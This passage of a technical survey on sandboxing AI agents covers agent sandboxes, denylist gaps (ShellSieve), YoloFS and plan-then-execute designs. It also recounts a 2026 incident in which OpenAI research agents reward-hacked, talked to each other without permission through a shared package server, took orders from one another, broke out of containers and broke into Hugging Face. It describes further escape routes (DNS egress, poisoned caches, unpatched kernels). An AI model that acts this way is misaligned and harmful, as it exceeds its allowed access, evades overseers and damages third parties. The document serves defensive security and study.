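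If the supplier's sales file is designed to trigger such an error in a library, the damage stays inside the module, but the module also holds the sales data. The attacker could falsify the figures, or send them elsewhere if the module can make web requests. Smaller modules with fewer imports limit this risk.

WebAssembly is also potentially vulnerable to timing attacks because it runs as machine code on ordinary processors. The W3C standard warns of this risk and leaves countermeasures to the embedder. Wasmtime includes some protections against Spectre, but its documentation describes them as basic.

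For a trading agent, the most serious risk may be a host function that works as designed. The agent has to be able to place trades, so the sandbox would let a ruinous one through. The Lean check is supposed to stop it, but Rashie acknowledges that an attacker might mislead the AI system that translates the rules, in which case Lean would approve a forbidden trade. The paper nevertheless argues that WebAssembly would keep the consequences inside the sandbox. WebAssembly could protect the server's files, but it would not prevent the trade.

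### Which forecasting steps could run unchanged

With Pyodide as the runtime, the five steps would work out roughly as follows:

| Step | Unchanged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Download the sales file | Usually no | The embedder has to supply a function for web requests |
| 2. Install the forecasting library | Sometimes | It must be pure Python or have a WebAssembly build, and usually needs Pyodide's own installer |
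| 3. Clean the data | Yes | A pandas script needs only its input file and enough memory |
| 4. Fit the forecast | Depends on the library | Some libraries start other programs |
| 5. Upload the report | Usually no | It needs a network function and a way to log in |

Whether step 4 works depends on which forecasting library the agent chooses. The statistics package statsmodels can fit many common forecasting models and has a Pyodide build. Prophet, a popular forecasting library from Facebook, normally fits its models by starting a separate compiled program, which Pyodide cannot do. An agent that writes code as if for ordinary Linux might choose Prophet and have to rewrite the script when it fails. The operator can avoid this by loading a suitable library in advance and telling the model which packages are available.

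Steps 1 and 5 are better left to the embedder. It can download the file from the supplier's address and put a copy in the module's folder. After step 4, it can upload the finished report with an access token that the module never receives. The Python code then needs no network function, although the embedder still has to check the report's contents before sending it.

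## Coding agents on a developer's own computer

Coding agents need to start other programs, which Pyodide does not allow. Claude Code and Codex therefore run ordinary programs directly on the developer's computer, which also holds the developer's passwords and private files. They rely on the operating system to limit what those programs can access.

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing framework. The agent's software starts each command under a profile of permitted actions, which the kernel enforces. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a small tool that, like Docker, uses namespaces to restrict what a command can see of the computer. Codex adds a filter on system calls. Any program the command starts is under the same limits.

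A flaw in the host's kernel could let a command escape the sandbox, as it could with a container. But the developer does not have to manage a container, and on a Mac the agent can use Mac tools.

### What each sandbox protects by default

Anthropic's manual for the Claude Code sandbox and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* give these defaults:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
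| Where commands can write | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Protected files inside the project | Claude Code's settings, editor settings, shell startup files and parts of Git's data | Git's data and two folders of agent settings |
| Network | No address until the user allows it | Off |
| Works directly on Windows | No | Yes |

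Most developers use Git to record versions of their files. Anthropic protects the settings files because a command that could edit them might expand its own permissions or add a program that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox.

The limits on reading are much looser. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and access tokens. Anthropic supplies no list of such files to block, so users have to name them. Users can also have Claude Code give the command a placeholder instead of a token. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on network traffic, then puts the real token into requests to addresses the user has chosen. The forecasting agent could upload its report this way in step 5.

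Some parts of Claude Code, including its file-editing tools and any MCP servers, run outside the sandbox. MCP tools in Codex do too, but a user can start an MCP server inside the sandbox with a separate command. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example.

By default, Claude Code also continues without a sandbox if a required component is missing. A user or administrator can configure it to stop instead, and a company that wants every developer to use the sandbox should do so.

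### Network access and approval prompts

When the forecasting agent downloads the sales file in step 1, Claude Code's sandbox works like this:

1. The download command has no direct route to the network. It can only contact the proxy.
2. The proxy looks for the supplier's address in the list of allowed addresses, which is empty at first.
3. Claude Code asks the user. One answer allows the address for the rest of the session, and another allows it in future sessions too.
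4. The proxy makes the connection, and the command saves the file in the project folder.

Access to the supplier's address then stays open while a third-party library runs in step 2, so the permission outlasts the step that needed it. In auto mode, where a classifier rather than the user reviews actions, Claude lists the addresses each command needs, and the permission ends with the command.

The proxy checks addresses but does not normally inspect encrypted traffic, so data can still leave through a permitted site such as github.com. Most database drivers do not use the proxy, so they cannot connect even to an allowed address.

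Codex asks for approval before it runs a command that needs the network. Users can turn network access on permanently in the settings, but this gives commands access to the whole internet unless they also turn on Codex's proxy. OpenAI (2026) describes a stricter internal policy for its own staff's agents, which allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

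OpenAI and Anthropic both use the sandbox to reduce approval prompts. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets the technical limits and a separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask. Under the usual policy, it asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox. Claude Code users can let sandboxed commands run without prompts or keep approving them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in internal use. Since users approve nearly all prompts, removing most of them probably loses little protection, but the 84% figure does not show whether people read the remaining ones more carefully.

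A second model can answer the remaining approval prompts. In Codex, a reviewer agent can approve or refuse a request to leave the sandbox. If it refuses, the main agent has to find a safer method or ask the user. OpenAI says this changes the reviewer without widening the sandbox.

Some common tools, including Docker, do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. When a command fails there, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve this, but if an earlier rule already allows the command, the retry can run without a new prompt. Users can turn retries off, but they then have to do some jobs by hand.

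When Anthropic introduced the sandbox, it claimed that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". In its current manual, it describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary". This is more accurate, because a sandboxed command can still read a lot and a user can easily let one run outside the sandbox.

### SideKernel, a microVM for Claude Code on a Mac

Prasakis presented SideKernel in October 2026 as a stronger sandbox that should still be easy to use. It puts Claude Code in a microVM, so the agent's commands go to a separate Linux kernel instead of the Mac's. A session starts as follows:

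1. The developer opens the project folder in a terminal and types `sidekernel`.
2. A program on the Mac, built on Apple's Virtualization framework, starts a new microVM with a stripped-down kernel and a version of Ubuntu.
3. A small program inside the microVM connects the project folder. Changes on either side appear on the other.
4. The developer starts Claude Code, which is already installed. A proxy on the Mac adds the login details to its requests to Anthropic, so that they do not have to be in the microVM.

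The agent can ask for a file from elsewhere on the Mac, but the user must approve the request outside the microVM. SideKernel also copies the user's Claude Code plugins and custom instructions into the microVM, and lets the user copy and paste between the Mac and the agent's session.

Prasakis accepted some risks for convenience. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the project folder. If it starts a server in the microVM, SideKernel automatically makes that server reachable from the Mac, which could expose the user to a malicious service. Apart from the connection to Anthropic, network access is either fully on or fully off. Steps 1 and 2 of the forecasting task would need it on, and the library's code could then contact any address.

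Each session gets a fresh microVM, but users can save the software they have installed and use it in later sessions. The analyst then doesn't have to reinstall the forecasting library every day. But if the library is malicious, saving it also puts the malware in every later sandbox.

The design follows from Prasakis's survey of coding-agent users. Of the 33 who had used a sandbox, eight mentioned trouble with networking, eight had to set everything up again and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Prasakis turned these complaints into 23 tests for whether a sandbox had a built-in way to do something. One checked whether a 10-gigabyte file stayed intact when shared, and another whether an installed package survived a restart.

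| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel did well on file sharing but, unlike Docker Sandboxes, could not limit the agent to a list of chosen addresses or show which ones the agent had contacted. None of the five could notify a program in the sandbox that a file had changed on the Mac, so a tool that rebuilds a project after every edit might not detect the developer's own edits.

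The scores favor SideKernel somewhat, because Prasakis developed it, chose the tests and ran them. The tests measured features, not security, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review. It supports only Claude Code, and the agent cannot test native Mac applications or use some Mac commands because it runs in Linux. Prasakis did not measure SideKernel's effect on speed or memory.

Making sandboxes easier to use may also attract few new users. Of the 35 people in the survey who had never used one, 21 had never considered it, while only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. A sandbox that is on by default, as in Codex, would probably reach more of them.

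### Why the project folder is a weak point

All these designs share the project folder, since the developer needs the agent's work. If the forecasting agent writes the cleaning script inside SideKernel in step 3, and the analyst runs it the next morning in an ordinary terminal, the script has the analyst's full access to the Mac. The microVM worked as designed, but it confined the script only while the agent was running it.

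The analyst chose to run that script, but other programs can use the agent's files less visibly. Code editors, Git and build tools read settings from the project folder, and some of these settings specify which programs to start. A file the agent was allowed to write in one step can therefore cause a program to run outside the sandbox later.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Pillar crossed the sandbox boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, mostly because programs outside the sandbox trusted what the agent had written. Cursor and OpenAI then fixed flaws in their products. Google gave two reports on Antigravity a lower severity because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit.

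Claude Code and Codex each have a list of protected files that is meant to prevent this. But each list has to include every file that some outside program might act on, and developers keep installing new programs. The makers also can't protect source code and build instructions, because the agent's job is to change them.

Project files can also be dangerous before the agent has done anything. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two flaws in Claude Code that could take effect when a user opened a stranger's project, before the user had confirmed that the folder was trustworthy. One allowed Claude Code to run the project's code. The other allowed a malicious project to obtain data, including the user's access keys for Anthropic's models. Both flaws were in Claude Code itself, not in Seatbelt or bubblewrap, and Anthropic fixed them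 in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65.

Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine for users who want its file tools and helper programs sandboxed too. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) instead describes three prototypes that send every command from Claude Code, Codex or another agent called Pi to a separate Linux sandbox, where the commands can access only the folders and network addresses that the user allows. Either method protects the rest of the computer better, but the analyst's editor still opens the shared folder from outside the sandbox.

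### ShellSieve and lists of forbidden commands

Many developers also give their agents rules about individual commands. A typical agent blocks commands on a denylist, runs those on an allowlist, and refers everything else to the user or a classifier. These rules match the text of a command and, unlike a sandbox, don't limit its effects once it runs.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, examined how well such denylists work. They collected 1,709 lists with 13,332 rules from projects on GitHub, and built a system called ShellSieve to search for gaps:

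1. A language model reads a command's documentation and suggests which of seven file operations the command can perform. The operations are reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or owner.
2. ShellSieve runs the command in a sandbox on specially marked test files and checks the result. If a command is supposed to delete a file, for example, the file must be gone afterward.
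3. When a test fails, the model receives the error message and can correct its suggestion a limited number of times.
4. ShellSieve compares the confirmed results with each denylist. If a list blocks one command for an operation but leaves another available, the list is fragile for that operation.

For each operation, the researchers calculated

fragile share = lists with at least one gap ÷ lists that block at least one command for the operation

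The result ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. A list that never mentions an operation does not count, because its author may not have wanted to forbid it. The problem was common in well-known and obscure projects, and among users of different agents. Even the list that Anthropic built into Claude Code's auto mode had a gap, which Chen and Lin reported to the company.

They found two main causes. People who write the lists overlook less familiar commands, and they deliberately leave out commands with many uses because blocking them would also prevent harmless work. Adding the missing commands would be a lot of work, since a list needs an average of 217 more to block an operation completely. It would also block more harmless work, because many of those commands have legitimate uses.

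The percentages probably overstate a little how often these lists fail. Someone who forbids the usual command for deleting files may only want to prevent a common accident, and the rule does that even if other commands can delete files too. The user or classifier may also refuse a command that gets past the denylist. Chen and Lin reply that users approve nearly everything, which fits Anthropic's figures. A denylist can catch some mistakes, but it provides little protection against an attacker who controls the agent and knows the list.

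A sandbox that blocks writes to a folder blocks them for every command, so it does not need a complete list of commands. But it is hard to say how much more protection that provides in practice. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of running agents' code and found that researchers almost never compare isolation and permission systems on a shared benchmark.

### YoloFS and reviewing changes before they count

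In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of file misuse by 13 agent programs. "YOLO mode" is a popular name for letting an agent act without approval. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and 83 describe weaknesses without a demonstrated effect.

Among the confirmed cases and attacks, 44% involved overwritten or damaged files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. About 42% affected something outside the project. The rest happened inside it, where the usual sandbox lets the agent write freely. When the reports gave enough information to judge, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent, and in 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

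The reports help explain why agents cause damage, but they do not show how often it happens, because people are more likely to write about a lost project than about a session in which nothing went wrong. Many incidents had several causes. The model contributed to the incident in 168 reports, the software around it in 218, and the user's review of its actions in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command whose effects the user could not reasonably have worked out.

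Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports. Some were too strict for tests or builds, so users turned them off, while others left important files exposed. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues propose moving the protection into the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files. Their system, YoloFS, runs on Linux and stands between the agent and all the real files. In their example, an agent builds a program that includes a malicious library:

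1. The build starts without a prompt. The library's code tries to read the key that the developer uses to log in to other computers. YoloFS blocks the attempt and asks the developer, who refuses.
2. The library also changes some files. YoloFS keeps the changes in a separate store, so the originals stay as they were.
3. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed and which access the developer refused.
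4. The agent notices the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries another library.
5. At the end of the session, the developer reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot do this itself.

YoloFS asks the developer before step 1 reads the secret, because nobody can undo a read. It can let the changes in step 2 go ahead because they are reversible. The developer's answer becomes a rule about the file, so it applies to every command and avoids the gaps that ShellSieve found in denylists.

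The separate store could easily become slow. OverlayFS, a Linux file system that some earlier systems used for this purpose, copies a whole file when an agent renames it. YoloFS instead records only that the new name refers to the old contents. It also keeps the snapshot history in a log that ordinary file operations do not have to read, so the agent's work does not slow down as snapshots accumulate.

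Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit the task, but they were still pending the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was 99% with or without YoloFS, and users had fewer prompts to answer when using it.

This partly solves the problem of the shared folder, because the analyst's editor and other programs outside YoloFS cannot read the agent's files until the analyst accepts them. But someone who approves prompts without reading them may accept a long list of changed files just as quickly, and the files then have the same effect as in any other shared folder. YoloFS also covers only files, so it cannot take back a report the agent has already uploaded.

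## OpenAI's research containers in 2026

OpenAI's research agents work on the company's own servers, and each agent's attempt at a task has a separate container. But in 2026 many of these containers shared a server for installing software. Agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and in July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

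### One container per run and a shared package server

OpenAI uses these containers to train and test models. Its August 2026 technical report on the incident also describes the earlier design. A container typically offered a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, so otherwise identical containers could have different permissions. Some tasks were supposed to run without internet access or tools, while others allowed limited browsing through WebCache, a service that fetched web content under central rules.

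Containers installed software through Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Artifactory could download packages from public registries and pass them on, so an agent in the forecasting task could install its library in step 2 even if its container had no direct internet access. OpenAI chose this arrangement to reduce outside connections and make installations more reliable.

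The internet connection had only moved from the containers to Artifactory. Code in a container could not contact an outside address directly, but it could send requests to Artifactory, which did. A serious flaw in Artifactory could therefore open a way out, however well the container worked.

By design, many runs also shared the same Artifactory login. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the server does not keep its users' activity separate. The three researchers, from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They point out that an agent could notice other agents installing packages even before any of them tried to communicate.

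### From the first messages to Hugging Face

The first messages came from agents that could not finish their tasks. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the files through Artifactory and failed, but left a file on the server. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note there for any other agent that might have it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. The shared login let agents write files, so they did not need a software flaw to do this.

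By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity at about the same time. But the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

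Much of the later activity came from tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran these tests without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On June 26, agents used another flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they did not have to stop it.

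On July 4 the agents sent so much traffic that Artifactory broke down. Staff then discovered the administrator access, took the server offline and rebuilt it. They also removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the functions they knew were vulnerable. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on July 6 and restarted the tests on July 7.

Within a day, agents had regained internet access through Artifactory, and they soon had a new message board. On July 10 an agent found 14 access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and shared them with the others. From July 11 to 13, agents used such tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on dozens of its servers. They took full control of at least one server and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over five days, according to InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents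 Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox*. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

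Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that by December 6 the European Commission had confirmed only requests for information, not a formal investigation.

### How one run could affect another

The agents could work together through a server that every container could contact, so they did not have to break into each other's containers. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the main message board in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them all isolated from one another.

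The shared login made this easier but was not essential. After staff removed it from new runs in July, agents built the second message board without logging in. Giving each run its own login would have made the agents easier to trace and their permissions easier to limit, but the service would still have connected them. Isolating each run more strongly would not have removed the connection either. If two companies' forecasting agents run in separate microVMs but install packages from the same server, one agent may still be able to leave something there for the other.

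The message board let agents build on each other's work, because a run's discoveries stayed on the server after the run ended. Instructions also spread through the board. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. This resembles prompt injection, except that no outside attacker wrote the text. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in.

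Artifactory could also have spread an agent's code to other runs. In July an agent replaced a trusted container image in the server's cache with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the altered image. If one had, it would have started with the agent's code already inside, even if its container had worked perfectly.

On July 19, agents based on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory's cache days before, and used them to regain administrator access.

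OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed, so rebuilding the server erased the board but not what the model had learned. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that training had, in rare cases, rewarded agents for improvised communication, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them. An operator who wipes every container and server between runs therefore still has to consider what the model learned in training.

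### The link with unsolvable tasks

Agents mostly turned to the message board when they were stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among them.

The contrast is even sharper than it looks from these percentages. If the 93% counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 213 tasks, since 198 is 93% of 213. That means at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved can have appeared on the board.

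A task that no model has solved may still have a solution. In ExploitGym, the agent must attack a program through one particular flaw. Wijk and colleagues call a task impossible if that flaw does not allow the attack. The benchmark's developers did not intend to include such tasks, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw allows the attack. Some of the 198 may be possible but too difficult for the models so far.

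The effects of an impossible task and a long run are also hard to separate. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board if they reasoned more. An agent with an unsolved task keeps working after others have finished, so it has more time to explore its surroundings. Either way, agents needed an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is now training its models to recognize a broken task and to ask for clarification or stop.

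OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since OpenAI also reports that many agents already had the answer and kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

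The lack of internet access made the spreadsheet task of May 8 impossible. An operator could make the same mistake with the forecasting agent by blocking the network but still telling the agent to download the sales file in step 1. The agent would then have a reason to look for a way around the block. The operator can avoid this by supplying the file or by telling the agent clearly that it may report the step as impossible.

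### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to four patterns:

- They cheated on their tasks, which researchers call reward hacking.
- They persisted with tasks that seemed impossible.
- They communicated without permission.
- They adopted goals from one another.

Training had encouraged some of this. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and the scoring system rewarded it for the copy.

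OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. The tests ran without the instructions, action reviews and safety filters that its public products use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software from a public product. This is encouraging, but a company that wants to measure a model's full hacking ability has to switch off at least some safeguards, such as the filters that block hacking, and must then rely more on the sandbox.

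The systems that monitor models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with hindsight from this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June staff had allowed the test to continue.

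*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) is more critical of the security work. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, objects that OpenAI did nothing when an internal team saw the message board in May, and calls the July repair a "band-aid". The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. But Green points out that OpenAI had also left a Linux kernel flaw unpatched for weeks after it became public. On July 19, agents used that flaw to escape from an Artifactory container and take over the host machine. Patching the kernel promptly would probably have prevented at least that step.

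The incident can therefore be read as a failure of security or of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI safety researchers have mostly seen it as an alignment problem, and they look for a middle ground between those researchers and the cybersecurity community. OpenAI's own account supports both readings, since agents that behaved better would not have attacked Hugging Face, and stronger protection on the package server would have made it much harder for these agents to try.

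### What OpenAI changed

On July 20 OpenAI put emergency measures in place. It required a microVM for every run in the research container environment, blocked all outgoing network traffic at first, and later removed Artifactory from the environment completely. The longer-term redesign responds to several separate failures:

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| High-risk or untrusted code must run in virtual machines | Agents escaped from containers and took over the machines underneath |
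| Two independent layers control the network, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster of machines | Blocking direct internet access left indirect routes open |
| OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the services that sandboxes can still contact | Artifactory carried messages between runs and gave agents a path to the internet |
| New tools will stop tests by workload, type of agent or task | Staff let a test continue after an alert in June and took hours to begin stopping the tests in July |

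The virtual machines strengthen the boundary around each run, but they would not have prevented the incident by themselves. On July 9 an agent took control of the virtual machine running its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent got out only by going through the package server, Artifactory, which was the weak point.

Virtual machines can also fail to contain models with strong hacking skills, as in the QEMU experiment that Schneier discusses. OpenAI's new design assumes that an agent may take over a sandbox, a supporting service or a whole machine.

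The second network layer is useful mainly because it is independent of the first. An agent that gains control of a machine may be able to change that machine's network rules, but firewalls elsewhere should still restrict its traffic. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent sandboxes and services from changing their own network limits. High-risk runs are no longer allowed to reach the internet indirectly through another service. If a task needs web content, they can use only a cached service.

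Of all the changes, hardening the supporting services most directly addresses the path the agents took. It is also difficult to complete, because an agent needs some services to do useful work. Removing Artifactory closed one path but also took away the normal way to install packages missing from the container image. Any replacement that lets many runs download packages needs the same scrutiny as Artifactory.

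The events of July 19 show why faster shutdown matters. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took over the machine running Artifactory. Under the new rules, staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

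When OpenAI published its plan on August 26, some research had resumed under the new controls, while other projects needed further upgrades. The largest planned training run of its kind was still on hold, and OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the planned changes, which were outside the scope of their investigation.

About a month later, an agent made another unapproved connection. Green reports that it reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and that OpenAI then paused further training of its latest internal model. Because the upgrades were gradual, the connection does not necessarily mean that the finished design failed. But operators often leave address lookups open when they block everything else, as in the hardened Kubernetes template described earlier, and they should treat these lookups as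 a possible form of egress.

### Green's argument about agents that read each other's messages

Green's broader argument concerns agents outside a laboratory that can influence each other. In a passage quoted in Willison (2026), Green warns that the incident contained the ingredients of a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one computer to the next. An agent worm would need a message that takes control of an agent, and an agent that passes the message on. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but they left instructions for each other in the package server, and those instructions changed what other agents did.

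Personal and office agents have many more ways to exchange text, including email, chat and shared documents. Suppose the forecasting agent reads a malicious instruction in the supplier's sales file and copies it into the report. In step 5, the agent uploads the report to the company's drive, where a colleague's agent reads it and copies the instruction into an email. Both agents could do this while staying inside their sandboxes and using only the services their operators had allowed.

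By this argument, sandboxing is necessary but not sufficient. A sandbox can prevent the colleague's agent from reading private files or contacting unapproved addresses, but it cannot detect a harmful instruction in a permitted email. A company also cannot remove email from an agent whose job is to answer it, whereas OpenAI could remove Artifactory because its researchers had other ways to supply software.

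How easily such a worm would spread is uncertain. Green cites OpenAI research showing that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, but had not seen one outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents may also have been unusually easy to recruit, because they ran with reduced safeguards and many were stuck on similar tasks, though some still refused. Agents with different tasks and stronger safeguards might refuse more often.

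OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which should help. Operators can also limit what an agent may do after it has read text from outside. For instance, they could let the forecasting agent upload its report to one folder but not send email, and a program outside the sandbox could check the report before other agents can read it.

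## Plan-then-execute agents with a fresh sandbox for each step

OpenAI's agents affected each other through a server outside their containers. The steps of a single agent's task can also affect each other inside one container. In the forecasting task, for example, a malicious library from step 2 is still in the container when the access token arrives in step 5. Del Rosario and colleagues propose a design that should make this harder. The agent fixes its plan in advance, and each step gets only the tools it needs and a new container for any code it runs.

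### A planner, an executor and a disposable container

Besides the planner and the executor, the design has an optional verifier, which checks the plan before anything runs. The verifier can be a person, a program with fixed rules or a model. If it is a model, it should have a different prompt from the planner or be a different model, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

The forecasting task would run like this:

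1. The planner reads the user's request and writes the five steps, with the tool that each one needs.
2. The verifier approves the plan or sends it back.
3. The executor takes the next step and receives only that step's tool. While it cleans the data, it has no upload tool.
4. If the step involves code, the software creates a new container from a small image, copies the code in, runs it, collects the output and any files, and destroys the container.
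5. The executor records the result and goes on to the next step.

An instruction planted in the sales file cannot add a step because the plan is already fixed. It also cannot make the executor upload anything in step 3, because the executor has no tool for that.

Neither restriction protects the data. *SPA* (2026) points out that an attacker may not need to plant an instruction. If an agent has to pay an invoice and the attacker has changed the account number on it, the plan runs as written and the money goes to the attacker. Similarly, a supplier could inflate last month's sales, and all five steps of the forecast would run as planned but produce a wrong result.

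A human verifier may not catch much either. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an expert approve the whole plan in high-risk work. But they also cite research in which involving users in planning did not consistently improve the plans, because people accepted plausible but wrong ones. Users in that research were better at catching errors in single actions, but Anthropic's testers usually approved a plainly dangerous command, so people may not be very good at that either.

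Creating a container for every small job can be slow, so the paper also suggests tiered isolation. An agent that runs code would always get a container, while one that only reads reports could run directly on the host with read-only access. The planner would assign each agent's role, and the software would set the isolation level to match.

This seems reasonable for steps that handle only trusted data, but reading can also be risky. A program that opens spreadsheets or PDFs can have flaws that a malicious file triggers, and on the host it may be able to read other files too. The planner could also mistakenly give a dangerous step weak isolation. It would be safer to base the isolation level on where the step's files and code come from, as well as on whether the step can change anything.

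### The forecasting task in one sandbox and in five

The overhead of fresh sandboxes depends mostly on how much data must move between them. The sizes and times in this example are illustrative. The sales file is 200 megabytes, the installed library is 500 megabytes and the cleaned table is 100 megabytes. The report is small enough to ignore. A sandbox takes one second to start, and files move in or out at 100 megabytes per second.

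If all five steps run in the same sandbox, each step can use the files left by the previous one. The steps run for 108 seconds in total and the sandbox takes one second to start, so the task takes 109 seconds. But the sandbox must have every permission that any step needs. If the library is malicious, it can leave a program running in the background that reads the sales file in step 3 and takes the token in step 5.

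With five fresh sandboxes, the operator has to decide what each one receives:

| Step | Copied in | Copied out | Network access | Access token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Download | Nothing | Sales file | Supplier's address | None |
| 2. Install | Nothing | Library | Package registry | None |
| 3. Clean | Sales file | Cleaned table | None | None |
| 4. Fit | Library and cleaned table | Report | None | None |
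| 5. Upload | Report | Confirmation | Company's drive | For the drive |

The illustrative times, in seconds, are:

| Step | Start | Load | Run | Save | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Download | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 2. Install | 1 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 36 |
| 3. Clean | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| 4. Fit | 1 | 6 | 60 | 0 | 67 |
| 5. Upload | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 108 | 8 | 129 |

The task takes 20 seconds, or about 18%, longer than in one sandbox. Starting the extra sandboxes takes 4 of those seconds, and copying files takes the other 16.

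In return, the background program from step 2 stops when its sandbox is destroyed. Step 4 still uses the library, because the forecast needs it, so any malicious code in the library runs again. That code has no network access or token in step 4, so it cannot steal anything directly. It can still falsify the forecast or secretly embed the sales figures in the report, which step 5 then uploads.

Real start times vary. *SpecBox* (2026) puts the delay on the order of seconds per tool call, and proposes starting the sandbox most likely to be needed while the model is still writing its request. In the example, this would hide most of the start time but none of the copying time. *SpecBox* also acknowledges that large transfers can still delay the agent.

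Downloading the container image can also slow each step. Cheng and colleagues used one image of about 1.1 gigabytes for all their tasks. Containers on the same machine can share it, but if each step ran on a different machine without a copy, the download would add 11 seconds per step at the speed assumed here.

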